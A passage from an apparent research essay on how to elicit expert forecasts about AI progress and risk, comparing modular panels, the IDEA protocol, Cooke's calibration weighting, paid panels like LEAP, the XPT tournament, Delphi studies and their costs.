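A panel can recover some of the information that a one-off modular survey loses. In simulations that Cooney and colleagues review, giving people different modules in successive surveys worked better than repeating the same ones. If experts answered one of three modules each month, they would complete all three in three months, and researchers could study how all the beliefs are related. Some of those beliefs would have changed in the meantime, which matters in a field that moves as fast as AI. Organisers could measure conditioning, the effect of earlier surveys on later answers, by recruiting a few new experts at random each month and comparing their answers with existing members' answers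 to the same questions.

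## Paying experts to think for longer

A modular survey gives each expert fewer hard questions, but it doesn't make those questions easier. Organisers can instead pay experts to spend longer on their answers. This appeals most to people who think haste is the main problem with surveys like ESPAI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, suggests that researchers may have given such different dates for HLMI and full automation because they were "just not thinking about the questions carefully". It adds that forecasting AI progress takes different skills from AI research, a problem that extra time might not solve.

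Murphy and colleagues designed LEAP partly in response to such worries. They argue that forecasting is slow and tiring, that long surveys put people off, and that a fixed fee gives nobody a reason to be accurate. So they include baselines and background information in the survey so that experts don't have to look them up, pay for each completed survey, and add prizes for accuracy. For decades, other fields have asked for more of experts' time, and two of their methods show how that time is used.

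### Two rounds with a discussion in between

The IDEA protocol, which Australian researchers developed largely for environmental problems, stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Suppose ten experts are estimating what share of US work hours AI will assist in 2030. They would go through these steps:

1. Each expert works alone and writes down the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident she is that the truth lies in her range. The extremes come first so that she doesn't fix on a best guess and build a narrow range around it.
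2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names.
3. The group discusses what the question means and what evidence people used. They don't have to agree.
4. Each expert revises her answers in private.
5. The facilitator combines the revised answers, usually by taking a plain average.

This requires eight numbers per question, compared with three for an ESPAI milestone. If the first estimate takes five minutes, the discussion ten and the revision three, a six-hour working day is enough for 20 questions. All 39 of ESPAI's tasks would take two days. These timings are assumptions, but they show why structured elicitations usually have few questions.

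Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups, which worked remotely to predict 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled group judgements almost always outperformed those of individuals. The second round improved both individual and group judgements, partly because discussion cleared up ambiguous wording.

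Comparing first and second answers can't show how much of the gain came from discussion and how much from looking at the question again. But clearing up ambiguity would have helped in the AI surveys. An ESPAI respondent who wrongly thinks she is dividing 100% between three periods has nobody to correct her, but in a group someone would probably notice that her numbers fall over time.

### Weighting experts by test questions

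In Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, part of the expert's time goes to testing how good her estimates are. Alongside the questions of interest, she answers about ten or more test questions from her field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each one she gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below her lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above her highest.

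Here are two invented experts with ten test questions each:

| | Below the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Dora | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Emil | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Emil's ranges were far too narrow, since six of the ten true values fell outside them. To score this, the analyst computes

D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

where N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true values that fell in each range and p is the share expected there. D is about 1.5 for Dora and 15 for Emil. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst gets from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Dora scores 0.68 and Emil 0.002.

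The analyst calculates each expert's weight by multiplying their calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if Emil's information score were three times Dora's, her weight would be over a hundred times his. Analysts often also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who fall below it.

An expert who typed arbitrary numbers would almost certainly do badly on this test. It is a much better check than asking her to tick "completely disagree", because it measures whether her numbers contain information about the world. It also catches people who try hard but are overconfident.

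But the weights depend a lot on luck. If one of Dora's true values had fallen just below her 5th percentile rather than just above it, her calibration score would have been 0.24 instead of 0.68. More test questions would help, but they would take time from the questions the organisers care about. Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) advises keeping an elicitation session to an hour. At two and a half minutes a question, that allows 24 questions, so ten test questions would leave 14 others.

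*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies. Weighted combinations of the experts' judgments beat plain averages in all but one. But this comparison used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours weighting. When 80% of the test questions were used to set the weights and the rest to judge the result, weighted combinations still won in 26 of the 33 studies. They won because they were more informative, although plain averages were better calibrated on the new questions.

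This is decent evidence that it is worth using part of an hour with an expert for test questions. It is harder to apply to HLMI forecasts, because a researcher who is well calibrated about next year's benchmark scores could still forecast the 2040s very badly. There are also no test questions with known answers that resemble a question about the end of paid work.

### What LEAP pays for

LEAP uses shorter surveys of five or six questions, which the organisers tell experts will take 30 to 40 minutes. Experts who complete every survey get $2,000 a year, or about $167 for each of roughly twelve surveys. The organisers pay superforecasters half as much and members of the public $8 a survey.

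| Group | Pay per survey | Median time | Pay per hour | Explanations over 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $167 | 44 minutes | $227 | 25% |
| Superforecasters | $83 | 90 minutes | $56 | 47% |
| General public | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 | Not reported |

The hourly rates are calculated from the medians. Superforecasters earn a quarter as much per hour as experts but spend twice as long on each survey and write more. This isn't surprising, because the fee is fixed and an expert who spends twice as long on a survey earns half as much per hour. The fee therefore gives experts a reason to take part but not to put in more effort. Those who write an average of 92 words for each forecast presumably do so out of interest, professional pride or hope of a prize.

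Answering "five or six questions" is also more work than it sounds. A question with three scenarios, two dates and three percentiles requires 18 numbers, about as many as the average ESPAI respondent gave for all their milestones. Extra time also doesn't guarantee that people understand the questions. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI use in school lessons because so many respondents misinterpreted it.

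The prizes do reward thinking. LEAP's organisers use proper scoring rules, which give an expert her best expected score when she reports what she believes. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, for which lower is better. Suppose an expert thinks an event has a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, her expected score is

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

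Paying experts more for a lower Brier score rewards both honest reporting and research. An expert who thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 30%, and 0.25 if she reports 10% or 50%. Suppose an afternoon's reading would move her estimate to either 10% or 50%, with equal chances. Her expected score would then be 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, for an average of 0.17. A large enough prize for the improvement would make the afternoon worthwhile.

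Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work by Ezra Karger and others as evidence that paying for accurate forecasts improves accuracy. But nobody can pay an accuracy prize in 2026 for a forecast about 2050, and nobody could ever collect one for correctly predicting human extinction. For some questions, such as the one about slow, moderate and rapid progress, the panel's own later answers determine which forecasts count as correct. That rewards experts for knowing what other experts think, which they can do well without having thought about AI.

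### Who stays on the panel

Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by 4% between the second and third. This looks more like some experts discovering early that the panel did not suit them than like fatigue, which would probably cause losses to continue or grow.

The figure of 23% for the fall in the number of experts may be too high. At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts, so a 23% fall would have left at most 261 in the second. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts, which implies a fall of no more than 18%. The two publications may count partial answers differently. *Wave 2* also covers 58 of the 60 superforecasters who took part in any of the first three waves.

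The best later figure comes from the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth waves. At most 399 could have completed the first, so at least 66% came back nine months later. That compares well with the German panel that Kraemer and colleagues studied, but the figure doesn't show how many people skipped waves in between. The tenth wave closed in July 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* has no respondent count for it.

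Older panels suggest that retention could get much worse. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) studies a central bank's survey of inflation forecasters, in which more than 130 have taken part since it began. The analysis relies on just 16 who answered often enough to be scored, and even they had long gaps. Participation also varied with the state of the economy, and the panel was often least stable when uncertainty mattered most. An AI panel could easily have the same problem, because AI researchers are busiest in the months when a new model changes everyone's forecasts.

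### Four months of argument

The XPT went much further than LEAP. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes four stages, with rewards for persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of people with similar backgrounds, then in teams that mixed experts and superforecasters. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments before making their final forecasts. Someone who worked through all 59 questions at every stage would have considered 236 forecasts, so participants could easily have tired even with months to finish.

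By the end, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that neither group had substantially changed the other's views.

The institute then tried a smaller exercise on this disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. The participants looked for forecasting questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. This is called an adversarial collaboration because people on opposite sides design the test together.

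At the end, the concerned group, all experts in the subject, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither had moved substantially towards the other. The groups expected that learning the answer to one of their best short-term questions would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would eventually cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics had evidently thought about how AI could go badly but expected it to take longer. People who had typed 0.12% without thinking would be unlikely to have such a specific view.

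### What it means when forecasts don't move

If disagreement about AI risk came mostly from careless first answers, we should expect it to shrink when people think harder. There is a statistical reason for this as well as a psychological one. Imagine that a first answer is made up of a settled belief plus random error, and that organisers pick two groups because their first answers are far apart. Some people will be in the high group only because their error happened to be high, and likewise for the low group. When they answer again with fresh errors, the groups should drift together:

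expected later gap = r × first gap

Here r is the share of the variation in first answers that comes from settled beliefs. If half the variation was noise, a gap of 20 points should shrink to about 10 even if nobody was persuaded. In the adversarial collaboration the gap stayed large, which suggests r was close to 1 for these participants.

Still, the argument assumes that people make new errors each time they answer. People remember their earlier answers, and someone who types 20% in a hurry and then defends it for several weeks may become attached to it. Participants also arrived with well-known positions, so they had probably thought about the subject before giving their first answers in the exercise. And failing to persuade people doesn't show that they were careful to begin with, because a careless forecaster can be stubborn and a careful one may change her mind as soon as she hears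 a good argument.

So the XPT and the collaboration make lack of effort an unlikely explanation for the disagreement among the people who took part. They say less about an ESPAI respondent who spends two minutes on extinction. For her, it is more useful to compare what similar experts say when they have different amounts of time:

| Elicitation | Time per person | Outcome | Median expert forecast |
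|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | About 16 minutes in total | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| LEAP, ninth wave | Typically 44 minutes in early waves | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| XPT | Dozens of hours over several months | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |

The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The outcomes and samples differ, so the table is not an experiment. But if quick answers were very different from considered ones, the table would probably show some sign of it, and all the experts' medians are between 2% and 10%. Superforecasters in the XPT had the same months to think as the AI experts but gave a median about eight times lower, so whom the organisers ask seems to matter more than how long they give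 people to answer.

Karger and colleagues found something similar in their survey of economists and AI experts, who spent an average of eight hours on it. The researchers attribute the remaining disagreement more to differing beliefs about AI's economic effects than about its pace. Careless errors would probably not produce such an orderly pattern.

LEAP has also repeated a question after nine months. In the first and eighth waves, panellists forecast how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technological impact, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of people stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

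Whether this is good evidence of stable beliefs depends on how much people differ from one another. If their first answers had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two people picked at random would be within a point of each other 62% of the time. The panel would then look nearly as consistent if each person's second answer were replaced with a stranger's. The correlation between each person's two answers would be more informative than the 74%.

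### More time and better forecasts

Stable forecasts can be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 short-term questions from the XPT that had answers by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. This suggests that neither group made much less effort than the other, but it doesn't show which group is right about 2100.

Both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes this and reports the same error in LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than expected. The set had only 15 problems, so one lucky solution adds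 almost seven points, but that can't explain most of the error.

Something similar happened in the eighth wave, when experts forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a new model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

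*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. In LEAP, superforecasters spend about three times as long on a survey as the public and twice as long as experts. Todd's comparison may not use the same forecasts, but accuracy doesn't rise steadily with time spent. Superforecasters may assume that things usually change slowly, which has served them well in geopolitics. If so, spending another hour applying that assumption to AI would not have helped.

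### A Delphi study with a very long list

The Delphi method is a cheaper way to organise deliberation. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and answer again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on AI from 2014 to 2024, and describes long time frames and expert dropout as traditional limitations of the method.

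MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used it with 272 experts and 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to dangerous capabilities. Experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity by 2030, first assuming business as usual and then assuming practical efforts to reduce the risk. They also rated how vulnerable 14 industries and seven types of actor were to each risk, and how responsible each type of actor was.

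An expert who answered every question would give 912 numbers in each round: 240 for severity (24 × 2 × 5), 336 for industries (24 × 14) and 336 for actors (24 × 7 × 2). At ten seconds each, a round would take about two and a half hours. Dividing the risks between experts would shorten this a lot, but each risk would have fewer ratings. If the organisers did not shuffle the risks, any fatigue would have affected the same ones each time and could have changed the ranking, which is one of the study's main results.

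The headline finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or a comparable loss of something intangible such as democratic norms. MIT reports the average expert's probability, which careless answers could inflate. As in ESPAI's early question, an even spread over five options gives the worst one 20%. If careful experts put a risk at 5% on average, a third of the panel answering this way would raise the published figure to

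⅔ × 5% + ⅓ × 20% = 10%

A third is a lot, and nothing suggests that so many experts gave an even spread. But where careful experts averaged 8%, one in six would be enough. Publishing medians, or the share of experts who answered this way, would show whether this is a concern.

### What the extra time costs

LEAP's second wave would have cost about $59,000 in fees at the standard rates, and a year of surveys with the same attendance would have cost about $710,000, excluding prizes and staff. If everyone who finished ESPAI in 2023 claimed the $50, the organisers paid out about $132,500. The same money would have paid 66 experts to take part in LEAP for a year. If answers had a standard deviation of 20 years, an average from 66 people would have a standard error of 2.5 years, compared with 0.4 for ESPAI's 2,650. Deliberation would have to reduce bias considerably to offset the larger standard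 error.

Panels that ask for more time also attract a narrower range of people. Of the roughly 4,000 experts in LEAP's expanded sampling frame, 280 (7%) completed a survey. The rate was 11% for policy experts and 3.5% for people from industry. Respondents were more likely than those invited to have ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously (28% compared with 14%), and less likely to work at a leading AI lab (8% compared with 18%).

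Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that the results hardly changed. This is a good check, but weighting only corrects for traits that the organisers measured, not for whether someone enjoys spending forty minutes a month on forecasts. People who enjoy it are probably more careful than average, which makes their answers better but less representative of what the whole field thinks.

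Discussion has a less obvious cost. Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel, and they cancel less when people have all listened to the same persuasive colleague. If n experts have errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the standard error of their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Discussion can make a group's average less accurate even when it makes each expert more accurate, because their errors become more correlated. Suppose ten experts start with errors that have a standard deviation of 20 years and a correlation of 0.1, so their average has a standard error of 8.7 years. If discussion cuts the standard deviation to 16 years but raises the correlation to 0.5, the standard error of the average rises to 11.9 years. In the reef study, pooled answers improved after discussion, which suggests that this needn't happen. IDEA uses private estimates and anonymous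 feedback partly to prevent it. The risk seems greater in a tournament that rewards people for being persuasive.

In a pilot for ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues found that offering $50 raised the response rate, but a response rate doesn't measure how hard respondents try. Suppose 10% of researchers would respond without pay and 15% with it. A third of the paid sample would then have responded because of the money. If half of that third typed whatever came to mind, these careless respondents would make up about 17% of the paid sample. But the people drawn by the money might equally be busy, conscientious researchers who needed a reason to spare the time, and the response rate would be the same. To learn whether payment affects effort, the organisers would have to vary the payment among people who had already agreed to take part, then compare their answers.

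AI systems have recently made some of this expense avoidable. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) already uses a group of AI models to produce weekly estimates of catastrophic risk, and lists their lack of fatigue as an advantage. For someone who only wants an accurate number, AI forecasts may soon be a better use of money than a human panel, at least for questions that resolve quickly enough to check. They can't replace a survey meant to find out what AI researchers believe.
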